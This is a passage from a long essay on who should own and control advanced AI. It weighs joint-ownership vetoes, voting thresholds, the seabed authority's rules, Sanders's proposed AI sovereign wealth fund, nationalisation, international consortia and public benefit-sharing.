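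The developer's share of the surplus depends heavily on how many parties negotiate. The developer keeps half if the public negotiates as one body, but only one part in 10,001 if 10,000 people negotiate separately and each has a veto. In the second case it would recover its costs and almost nothing more, so it would have little reason to take on a difficult project.

The timing of a veto matters as well. Suppose a model costs 60 to train and will then earn 100. If the developer and the public agree before training to split the profit evenly, the developer recovers its 60 and each side gains 20. If the public waits until the developer has spent the money and then threatens to block the release, the two sides are dividing the full 100, and an even split leaves the developer 10 short of its costs. A developer that expected this would not train the model. A sensible rule would therefore settle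 any payment before the spending begins and allow later refusals only on grounds of safety. The safety veto has to remain available after training because that is when testers can run the model.

### Whether anyone is free under such a veto

Able owns his arms, but he may not dig with them unless Infirm agrees, and Infirm may not sit on a particular rock if Able objects. Critics say that a veto over every use of the world makes people's ownership of themselves merely formal. Cohen accepts much of this criticism and provisionally concludes that real joint ownership of the world determines the whole outcome and leaves people's other rights "merely official".

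Cohen answers that a defender of capitalism can't consistently make this objection, because a worker without property also needs someone else's permission to use what he needs to stay alive. Cohen notes that Nozick still counts such a worker as owning himself. Nozick would also say that a worker whose labour nobody wants to buy has no grievance even if he dies, because he would have died in a world without private property too. If this thin self-ownership is enough for the worker, it is enough for Able, and self-ownership is compatible with an equal division of the product. Otherwise, Nozick's own system fails to secure adequate self-ownership for many workers.

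The libertarian reply in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* is that joint ownership always makes self-ownership merely formal, while capitalism does so only in the peculiar case where just two people exist and one of them owns everything.

This reply has some force. If a worker has ten possible employers, each as likely to refuse him as to hire him, he needs only one to accept and will fail about once in a thousand times. If a person needs the consent of ten joint owners, each as likely to refuse as to agree, he will succeed only about once in a thousand times. Cohen is right that both depend on others, but the worker depends on them far less. The reply doesn't help someone whom no employer wants, because he is in Infirm's position but lacks Infirm's veto.

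Another libertarian, Tom Palmer, argued in 1998 that Cohen's reasoning about bargaining fails even if we grant him joint ownership. There is reason to doubt that Able and Infirm would end up equal. A person who is more afraid of the talks failing usually settles for less, and the two men may not be equally afraid. Able might also work slowly after the deal if he resents its terms. Cohen acknowledges that theorists disagree about how such bargains end. His narrower claim is that being the producer gives Able no advantage by itself, which doesn't require an exactly equal result.

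In *Self‐ and world‐ownership* (1998), Weinberg defends Cohen against Palmer, Richard Epstein and Am Feallsanach, arguing that they misunderstand the purpose of his example. Cohen uses joint ownership to test Nozick's argument and does not propose it as a political programme. Nozick's argument requires great inequality to follow from people's ownership of themselves. Able and Infirm formally own themselves as fully as Nozick could ask, yet neither has much more than the other, so the inequality must come from a further assumption about who owns the world. This point holds even if nobody would want to live under joint ownership. Cohen eventually rejected self-ownership too.

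Weinberg adds that the critics are wrong to think the world's original ownership matters for settling political disputes. For AI this is at least partly right, because even if all knowledge had once belonged jointly to humanity, we would still have to decide whether a veto is a good way to govern a model that did not exist then.

Vallentyne calls joint ownership implausible, referring to a version that requires collective consent before anyone takes a natural resource as private property. This is milder than a veto over every use, since people might still walk on the land or drink from a stream without asking. Under the equal-share proviso Vallentyne prefers, Infirm would receive a share of the land's value but could not stop Able from farming.

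### Ten thousand signatures

Two owners can at least talk to each other, but suppose a project needs the consent of 10,000 people, each of whom independently has a 0.1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. With 1,000 people the chance is a little better than one in three, and with 100 it is about 90 percent. For the world's 8.2 billion people to have an even chance of all agreeing, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 12 billion.

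People's decisions are not really independent. A well-explained project might win over nearly everyone, and a frightening accident might turn thousands against it at once. The calculation also ignores that the veto itself gives people a reason to refuse. Suppose the project would produce a surplus of $1 million, and 9,999 owners have already signed for $50 each. About $500,000 remains, and the last owner can demand nearly all of it. Everyone can see the advantage of signing last, so even people who want the project may hold back.

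An owner who vetoes a decision to get a better deal is called a holdout. Holdouts are hard to deal with because they look just like people with sincere objections. A woman who refuses to sell her house to a railway may love the house or may be waiting for a better price, and she will say she loves it either way. Giving every owner a veto also lets outsiders block a decision by bribing just one of them. In eighteenth-century Poland, where one deputy could break up a session of parliament, foreign powers repeatedly paid deputies to do so.

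A slightly lower threshold removes most of the difficulty. If the project needed consent from 99 percent of the 10,000 people instead of all of them, it could go ahead despite 100 refusals, and with the same probabilities we would expect about ten. No single owner could then demand the last half million. But the ten or so people who sincerely object would have to put up with the result.

### Choosing a threshold

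In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated this as a trade-off between the harm a person can expect from decisions others make against her will and the time and effort spent reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and disappears under unanimity because she can block anything that hurts her. The time and effort rise with the number of people who must agree, and climb steeply as the requirement approaches unanimity because of holdouts. The best rule for a given kind of decision minimizes the sum of the two.

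The table uses invented figures for the burden on each person. The burden of deciding is 5, 10, 20 and 200 at the four thresholds. The burden of being outvoted is 50, 30, 10 and 0 for a serious decision, a tenth of that for a minor one and a hundred times that for a grave one.

| Share who must agree | Total cost, minor decision | Total cost, serious decision | Total cost, grave decision |
|---|---|---|---|
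| 51 percent | 10 | 55 | 5,005 |
| 67 percent | 13 | 40 | 3,010 |
| 90 percent | 21 | 30 | 1,020 |
| 100 percent | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A bare majority is best for the minor decision, and 90 percent for the serious one. Unanimity is worth the enormous effort of reaching it only when being outvoted would be a disaster. So Buchanan and Tullock's approach doesn't support a veto over every AI decision. It would suggest a low threshold for deciding whether a town hall uses a chatbot and a very high one for decisions about a model that might kill people all over the world.

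However, this approach is biased, because it counts what people lose when a decision goes through against their wishes but not what they lose when somebody blocks a decision they wanted. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that if someone minds both equally and doesn't know which side she will be on, simple majority rule is the voting rule least likely to disappoint her. A high threshold is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that acting wrongly is worse than failing to act. There is such a reason when the decision is a gamble with everyone's life, because extinction is permanent, while a delay can end. For a model that reads X-rays, failing to act may be worse.

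Giving vetoes to groups instead of individuals also makes agreement easier. If 171 states each had a veto and an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, all of them would agree only 18 percent of the time. If they formed four blocs, each with the same chance of refusing, all four would agree 96 percent of the time. But a bloc's decision binds its dissenting members, just as a state's decision binds its dissenting citizens. A commission that could block a release on the public's behalf would therefore be a form of public control, because a citizen who disagreed with it could not block anything herself.

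### How states share the deep seabed

The ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, which holds nickel, copper, cobalt and other metals, is the closest thing in practice to a valuable resource that the whole world owns together. States agreed in *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994) that this area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority, whose members are 171 states and the European Union, decides who may explore for minerals there and who may mine them.

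The International Seabed Authority explains that its Assembly, made up of all the members, approves the budget and the regulations recommended by a smaller Council. GRID-Arendal's *The International Seabed Authority governance structure* lists five groups that fill the Council's 36 seats: major consumers of the metals, major investors in seabed mining, major exporters, states with special interests such as small islands and landlocked countries, and states chosen for geographical balance. For voting, each of the first three groups is a chamber, and the developing states in the last two together form a fourth.

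The regional groups agreed on 10 Council seats for Africa, 9 for Asia and the Pacific, 8 for Western Europe and others, 7 for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 for Eastern Europe. That makes 37, one more than the Council has, so every group except Eastern Europe agreed to take turns giving up a seat, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026).

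The Council's voting rules let different members block different decisions. It can adopt mining regulations only by consensus, so any of its 36 members can hold them up by formally objecting. But once the Authority's expert commission has recommended an application, the Council can reject it only if two thirds of those voting oppose it, including a majority in each of the four chambers, as *towards the abyss* describes. The chamber of major consumers has four members, currently China, Italy, Japan and Russia. A majority there is three, so any two of them could save an application that the other 34 Council members wanted to reject.

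Cohen's version of joint ownership lets a single owner prevent a use, whereas this second rule lets a small minority prevent a refusal.

The Authority has been working on its mining code since 2000. It has rules for exploration, and by July 2026 had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has never authorised commercial mining. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that when the Council met in March 2026, members still disagreed about how to share the benefits, who would be liable for damage and how to pay for environmental harm. The July meetings also ended without a code, and RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) predicts that the negotiations will continue into 2027.

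Whether 26 years without mining counts as failure depends on what one thinks of mining. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that more than 45 countries now want a moratorium until scientists understand the effects on marine life. For them, the delay has protected the seabed. For a company that is ready to mine, the delay means nobody is benefiting from a resource that belongs to everyone. We also can't tell from the record how much of the delay is due to the voting rules. Some of it comes from ignorance about the deep sea, and consensus on these questions would be hard to reach under any procedure.

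The scheme also gives no veto to many of the people it affects, even though they are part of the humanity that owns the seabed. Indigenous advocates from the Pacific helped draft provisions on their cultural ties to the ocean, but only states decide on the text. "This is not voted on, and we have no vote," Frank Murphy of French Polynesia told Grist for *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*. He said negotiators had removed everything his side added the first time.

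### A country that stays outside

The United States never joined the Authority. A 1980 US law allows it to license American companies to mine the international seabed, and in January 2026 its ocean agency revised the rules so that a company can apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres in the Pacific. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that parts of this area overlap with areas where the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority. The company expects the permit process to finish by the end of March 2027.

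In the bargaining formula, the American route raises the company's no-deal payoff. When only the Authority could license mining, a company got nothing without the Authority's consent. Now the company can threaten to leave, so the other states can expect a smaller share of any deal. Legal risks weaken the threat, because mining without the Authority's permission arguably breaks customary international law, and other countries' courts might act against the minerals or the company. The Authority is also investigating whether contractors, including the firm's two subsidiaries, have broken their obligations. But the threat has already had some effect. In March the Authority's secretary-general said she wanted to finish the code by the end of the year, after earlier suggesting it could take several years. Grist attributes the change partly to the American push.

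Critics of the Authority's response doubt that rushing will help. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which wants a moratorium, told Grist that adopting a code would not bring back those acting unilaterally. If she is right, the members could weaken their rules to keep miners in the system, and the miners could still leave.

### Vetoes that could work for AI

A veto is only as strong as its holder's ability to withhold something others need. Infirm's refusal counts because Able has no other land. A country with neither advanced chips nor large data centres could vote against a model in a world assembly, but a developer in California could train it regardless. Some states control things that developers need. The Netherlands, for example, can refuse export licences for ASML's machines, on which makers of the most advanced chips depend. These states already hold a kind of veto,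 which they acquired through industrial history and use for their own purposes. An agreement could not bind anyone without taking these states into account, but if it relied on them alone, the rest of the world would have no more say than it has now.

Individual vetoes work where each person's refusal can take effect separately. An author could withhold her books from training, and the developer could still train on millions of others. A patient could ask that a doctor read his scan without AI, and the hospital could still use the model for the next patient. These refusals create no holdout problem because the developer and the hospital don't need unanimous consent, but for the same reason they give no one a say in whether the model exists.

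A decision such as whether to train a model that could endanger everyone can't be divided into individual shares. People outside the developer's country can have power over it only through states or other large groups. The seabed's voting rules show that what happens when no decision is reached can then matter more than the voting threshold. In a council of 36 members with a two-thirds rule, any 13 members can stop a model if 24 votes are needed to approve it, but any 13 can keep it from being rejected if 24 votes are needed to reject it.

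A defensible version would apply to few decisions, perhaps only training or releasing models above a stated level of danger. Approval would need a large majority that included most members of each regional group, so that rich countries could not accept a risk on behalf of poor ones. A refusal would expire after a few months unless the council renewed it. Payments to the public would be settled separately, before training, so that nobody could use a safety objection to raise the price. Even this arrangement would fail if a country with enough chips stayed outside it, as the United States has stayed outside the seabed treaty. It would also differ greatly from joint ownership, since most people would have no individual veto.

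### Whether blocking something can wrong people

Imagine that hospitals want to use a new model that detects blood poisoning early and would save 100 lives a year. On a council where every member has a veto, one member blocks it for ten weeks, and about 19 patients die who would otherwise have lived.

The council member stops one party from helping another, which is usually harder to justify than withholding something you made yourself, as Nozick's medical researcher does with his drug. A man who stays on the beach while a swimmer drowns may have failed in a duty to help, but if he holds back the lifeguard, he has done something closer to killing. Joint ownership complicates the comparison because the veto holder partly owns what the rescuer needs, like someone who owns half the lifeguard's boat. Most people would still say that he must let the lifeguard use the boat and ask for payment later.

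Whether he wrongs the patients depends partly on why he blocks the model. If it could also help terrorists make a disease, and he blocks it until someone has checked, he is protecting himself and others from a risk they did not accept. The patients have suffered a terrible loss, but he probably has not wronged them, as long as he had good evidence of danger and the check took no longer than necessary. If he knows the model is safe and is holding out for a larger payment to his country, he is using the patients' lives to bargain. They have a complaint against him even if his country deserved a larger share, because he could have let the hospitals start using the model while the argument about money continued.

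The case is less clear when he blocks the model because he thinks machines should not make medical judgements. People may refuse such treatment for themselves for any reason. But a patient who wants it can reasonably ask why someone else's view of medicine should decide whether she lives, and his owning a share of the model is a weak justification.

Under Cohen's assumptions, Infirm never has to face such a question. He isn't spiteful, and his refusals harm nobody except Able, who can end them by offering better terms. With billions of owners, most of the people harmed by a refusal have no part in the dispute. In the example with four people, if the owner and the user can't agree on how to divide the 60 points, the person abroad loses his 15 even though he asked for nothing unreasonable.

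A veto that its holder can use at will is also the kind of power that Pettit and Spafford object to in companies. The blocked patient depends on the veto holder's permission, and he can leave her worse off without owing her anything. Giving everyone a veto makes this power mutual, which is somewhat better than leaving it with a few executives, but someone with a treatable illness gains little from being able to block other people in return. She would be better protected if anyone who blocked a use had to give reasons by a fixed date to a body that could overrule them.

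## Testing public ownership and public votes in the companies

Public ownership avoids the holdouts that make joint ownership unworkable, because a state can decide for millions of people without each person's consent, though this means overruling those who disagree. Whether this improves on private control depends on which rights the state takes over. It can own a whole company, hold voting shares in a company that others help run, or build its own system without taking control of the companies.

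| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can object | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state ownership | Ministers or a public agency | Voters, legislators and courts | Outvoted citizens and people abroad |
| Voting public stake | Managers, under a board that public and private shareholders elect | The public's representatives, by voting; citizens only through the politicians who appoint them | Customers and people abroad |
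| State-built system beside private ones | The state for its model, each company for its own | Users, by switching; voters, about the state's model | People at risk from the private models |

### What the Sanders bill would do

The most detailed plan for a voting stake is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a 50 percent tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The Treasury would get half of every class of share, so even founders whose shares carry extra votes would have their voting power halved, for example from 60 percent to 30 percent.

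The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill counts chips, data centres and advanced robots as AI, along with models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, so the tax would cover both Nvidia and OpenAI. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

A company would owe more tax whenever it issued shares to investors or staff, although Sanders calls the tax a one-time payment. For each share it sold, it would have to give the fund another. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer and then raises $10 billion from new investors. It is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion, although the fund paid nothing. The earlier private shareholders' stake has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion. This would hurt companies that still depend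 on investors' money. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

### Whether half the votes can command a company

If every private shareholder votes against the fund, the result is a tie and the motion fails. The fund could therefore block a merger or a change to the company's charter against united opposition, but it could not force one through. It would rarely face united opposition. If the holders of a fifth of the private shares didn't vote, the fund would win by 50 to 40. If one investor who owned 1 percent supported it, the fund would win by 51 to 49.

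Shareholders rarely vote on the decisions that matter most to outsiders, such as when to release a model. Managers make those decisions, and the board can overrule them. The bill requires the fund to put as many directors on each board as its shares allow, probably about half. On a board of eight, the fund's four directors could block any proposal that needed the board's approval. But if the managers already had authority to release a model, a tied board couldn't stop the release or dismiss the managers.

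In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promises that the public's votes would "block decisions that hurt the American people". To block a release like Astra's, the fund would first need a rule requiring a board vote on such releases, and it would need at least one ally to pass that rule.

The bill might also disrupt an existing limit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors through a special class of shares. If the fund received half of that class, the trustees and the fund would have to agree on each director or leave the seat empty.

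A government can get a narrower veto without taking half the shares. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the federal government veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share covering the release of dangerous models would give the public a clearer veto than a tied board does, and shareholders would keep the income.

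### Who would control the fund

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. The bill doesn't specify how the commission would make decisions, but if it used simple majorities, four members voting together would control it. A party that held the presidency and the Senate could fill four seats on its own.

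The bill sets no minimum length for the lists either, so a leader who submitted a single name would in effect make the choice. Members would serve five-year terms. Because the bill does not stagger them, most of the first seven members would probably leave at about the same time.

The commission would have real safeguards. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, or work for any of them for five years after leaving office. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal.

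Sanders's office objects that fewer than a dozen people now dictate the future of AI. Under his bill, four commissioners could block major decisions across the American AI industry. They would answer to elected politicians and would not get rich from their votes, which is an improvement. But the bill would not give customers any new right to a hearing when a company closes their accounts.

### What the thousand dollars depends on

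The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year. Sanders's office expects the fund to hold $7 trillion, and 5 percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Congress would have to vote to spend the money, and could use some or all of it for health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

If $7 trillion is half, the businesses the tax covers must be worth about $14 trillion. Frontier AI companies could account for only part of this. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion when the bill appeared, according to the Associated Press. Much of the rest would have to come from chip makers and owners of data centres. The estimate uses market prices from June 2026 and assumes that the tax would not lower them. But investors might pay less for shares in a company where half the votes belonged to commissioners who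 could put workers or the environment ahead of profit.

The fund would also need cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expected the money to come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Private shareholders would receive as much in dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the fund $350 billion. Based on its June valuation, Anthropic would have had to pay about $48 billion of that, slightly more than its annualised revenue in May, which Fortune puts at nearly $47 billion.

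Roll Call also reports that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill requires only that payments not depend on a sale. That may leave the commission free to sell shares if it chooses.

| Assumption | Available each year | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate: $7 trillion, 5 percent paid out | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Share prices fall by half | $175 billion | $515 |
| Companies pay dividends of only 1 percent | $70 billion | $206 |
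| The fund holds only half of Anthropic, at its November offer price | $37.5 billion | $110 |

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose no money even if the bubble burst. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but families and housing programmes that had come to rely on the payments would lose them.

Existing shareholders, including people with modest pensions, would lose money immediately. A worker with $10,000 of the affected shares in her retirement account would lose $5,000. In return she would get an equal share of a fund worth about $20,600 per American, though she could not sell that share. She would probably come out ahead, while someone who held $100,000 of the affected shares would not.

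The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property but not when it collects a tax, so the courts might have to decide whether the bill takes property or imposes a tax.

The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it and the president signs it first. Sanders could reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump has been discussing voluntary stakes instead (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026), and overriding a veto would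 take 67 senators if all 100 voted.

### Whether the state should own the laboratories

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna 2026) sets out their case before replying to it. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can destroy cities as well as generate electricity. They also fear that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, they think the public deserves a return on the research it paid for. This last argument supports a payment to the public, but it doesn't show that the state should run the laboratories.

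Khanna responds to the safety argument by saying that inspectors can fence off uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. This is true of DeepSeek's R1, which no government could now recall, but less true of a new frontier model, because the company keeps the weights on guarded servers and needs an enormous data centre to train it. Khanna accepts that the nuclear comparison has some merit for these models, and even concludes that the state must "hold the keys to the small number of systems capable of a meltdown". This brings him close to Baig and Annett, though they still disagree about whether such control requires public ownership.

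A regulator can hold them too. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in the most advanced AI development until new safety rules were ready. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

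Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a milder, bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Either bill would stop a release more reliably than holding half the seats on a board would. But an owner can examine everything inside the company without knowing in advance what to ask for. A law that placed inspectors in the laboratories would remove much of that advantage.

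Full ownership would also be expensive if the state compensated the owners. Buying Anthropic at its offer price would cost about $4,400 per American.

Khanna expects nationalised laboratories to be safer, but also slower and less capable, because bureaucracies favour caution over experiment. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues, much as Nozick did, that officials would have to choose which new ideas to support. He thinks this also counts against "soft" nationalisation, such as equity stakes, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

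Slowness would be worse for some people than for others. A patient waiting for a cure has reason to fear it. The displaced claims assessor could have used the extra time to retrain, and a farmer abroad who gains nothing from AI might welcome longer testing. But if only one country's laboratories slow down, the farmer may be no safer.

### A public system beside the private ones

Thierer's argument is much weaker against a state that builds its own model and leaves companies free to build theirs, since nobody has to stop experimenting. A public laboratory that sold access near cost would limit what companies could charge, and it could serve security researchers whom the companies had turned down. The journalist who depends on the paperwork company would also be safer, because she could switch to the public model, and switch back if the government mistreated her.

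The main obstacle is money. According to the Congressional Research Service, Britain launched a £500 million fund (about $675 million) in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. Anthropic raised about 120 times as much in one share sale. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public model whose weights anyone may download, but it was well behind the leading models.

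A public model could explain hospital letters and fill in tax returns without leading the field, so a government could, at a modest cost, protect people from depending on one company for these tasks. But such a model wouldn't reduce the dangers of private frontier models, and a government that tried to match those models would add another competitor to the race to build them.

### The regulator as shareholder

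A government that owns part of a company profits when the company grows. Axios calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If a new safety rule lowered the value of all the companies in Sanders's fund by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion, and a full 5 percent payment would fall by about $103 per person. Voters as well as officials would have a financial reason to oppose the rule.

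The US government has agreed or announced stakes in 41 companies, including about 10 percent of Intel. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* says that 22 of the 41 had only been announced. It quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, who asks which company would get the contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Cato campaigns for small government, but supporters of regulation have as much reason to worry about that conflict.

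Reason adds that politicians can't know which companies will matter in ten years. In the 2010s some wanted to regulate Facebook as a public utility, which Reason suspects would have made its dominance permanent. Instead, the share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022. Sanders's bill partly avoids this problem because newcomers would join the fund when they passed $200 million in AI revenue. But they would have to give up half their shares just as they became serious competitors.

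The fund would own half of every large AI company, so it would have no reason to favour one over another. The bill requires the fund's directors to promote public safety, worker welfare and fair competition, even when this reduces profit. The American Action Forum objects that directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

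Enforcing the ban might do more harm than leaving it unenforced. A common owner is well placed to make competing AI companies stop at the same time, but under the bill, a commission that voted for the same delay at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might be breaking the law that created it.

### When the government has the power

Suppose the government takes over the paperwork company, and the journalist now criticises ministers instead of executives. She is still dominated if the government can close her account at will. In one way she is worse off, because the same government runs the police and the tax office. But many democratic constitutions forbid governments to punish criticism, and public authorities often have to give reasons for their decisions. A private company may usually choose its customers. If a court can restore her account quickly, she may have more protection than she had before.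 In a country without independent courts, she would have much less protection under public ownership.

Governments also put pressure on companies they don't own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a scandal, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board reversed that decision by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips to China, so its directors had reason to listen.

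CBS News reports that Trump has raised the idea of a government stake in Nvidia, which would add shareholder votes to this influence. He also owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Senate Democrats have promised an investigation. Nvidia's customers have no comparable way to hold its managers to account, but the investigation will come after the decision. The midterm election results will give it much more force.

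More capable AI might weaken such checks. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people have sometimes refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems able to do this work could let a small group seize power without human cooperation on that scale. The group could be led by company executives or heads of state. Full state ownership would put the strongest models and the armed forces under the same government, so it would need stronger safeguards than a voting stake or a public model that competes with private ones.

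State ownership doesn't always give the public a say either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government's investments in AI firms often entitle it to take part in the firms' decisions. Chinese citizens can't vote that government out.

### People outside the owning country

Sanders's bill opens with findings that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth must benefit humanity, but it directs the payments to the American people. If the world's 8.2 billion people shared the $350 billion equally, each would get about $43. Under the bill, an American could get $1,030 without ever having published anything, while a Kenyan novelist whose book helped to train a model would get nothing.

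Some foreigners would pay for the scheme. Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders's office mentions as a precedent, owns shares in American technology companies on behalf of Norwegians. They would lose half the value of the fund's stakes in the affected companies and receive no payment.

For people abroad, American public ownership would still be exclusive control by somebody else. They couldn't vote for the officials in charge but would bear the risks of those officials' decisions. At present a foreign customer needs permission from both the company and the American government. Members of Congress, for example, are considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. Under state ownership, the government alone would decide. It may refuse foreign customers for strategic reasons, even though a company would usually want their money.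 A government could also be more generous than a company and give hospitals in poor countries free access, but that access would then depend on another country's elections.

Khanna writes from Singapore, which mostly builds applications on models that others own. He says the country's interest is in making sure AI is governed well when it arrives. Singapore can set conditions for selling AI there, whether a company or a state owns it. But it cannot require a foreign laboratory to serve Singaporeans or stop it from training a dangerous model.

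### International projects

Several countries could own an AI system together. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

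Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a similar proposal for AI in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced systems. In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model. Intelsat tied each member's votes to its investment, and the United States began with about 61 percent of the votes.

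A group of countries can shut out foreigners just as one country can. A project run by the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea would represent about 1.1 billion people, or 13 percent of the world's population. Adding China and India would raise that share to nearly half. If the project had a monopoly, people in the remaining countries would have no other supplier.

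So the terms for outsiders matter as much as the number of members. A fair project would let any country join on published terms and let hospitals and researchers in non-member countries buy access at the members' price. An independent tribunal could hear complaints from anyone the project refused. The project's accidents could still harm non-members, so they would also need the right to see its safety evidence and to delay a dangerous training run while outside experts examined it.

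The countries with the leading companies would give up the most by joining. In the bargaining formula, they have a high no-deal payoff, so they would probably demand a large share of the votes, as the United States did in Intelsat. Giving them that share might persuade them to join, but it would leave everyone else with less influence. They have little reason to accept equal votes unless they come to fear the race more than they value leading it.

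## Testing private control with payments or access for the public

Leading AI companies and their home countries might agree to share money long before they agreed to share votes. If the only complaint against private control were that too few people benefit from it, a company could answer it by paying enough to the right people while keeping control of its models, board and release schedule.

### A claim to benefit without a claim to decide

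Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world, including people who contributed nothing, has a claim to some of the material gains from advanced technologies. The claim covers technologies that change many parts of life and can be expected to create enormous value, as electricity did and AI may. The shares don't have to be equal, so inventors can keep more than others, but not everything.

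They separate this claim from a right to a say in how a technology is governed. They think people probably have that right too, but they do not argue for it. A company could therefore satisfy their claim completely and still make every decision itself. Both work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, though they write that the views are their own. Their conclusion would cost Google money but would not reduce its control. That is no reason to reject the argument, but the argument leaves the question of control open.

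Their two opening examples show how much can depend on whether an invention is shared. The Chamberlen family kept its obstetric forceps secret for over a century. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, which halved the rate of injury in accidents. Volvo patented the design but let other manufacturers use it for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

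Nobody outside Volvo gained a vote in the company, so the example supports the idea that a firm can do right by the public and stay private. But Volvo gave up the right to exclude others from the seat belt design, and after that no car maker depended on Volvo's goodwill to use it. A company that paid the public a dividend but kept its AI model to itself would give up much less.

### The grounds for the claim

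Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give four grounds besides the debt for shared knowledge, the first of which is human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. States have the first duty to secure such rights, but when a state fails, the duty may pass to whoever can help, which could be an AI company. The argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

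The argument from beneficence has no such limit. Someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, and a company with a useful model can often extend it to more people cheaply. To the objection that the model cost billions to build, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should measure the cost against the size of the gain. By that measure, though, a healthy person might have to give a kidney to a stranger, since a kidney is a small loss compared with a life. They acknowledge that on some views the absolute size of the sacrifice always matters. The argument also makes it hard to say whom the company wrongs. A rich man who never gives to charity acts badly, but no particular poor person can claim that he has withheld something that belonged to her.

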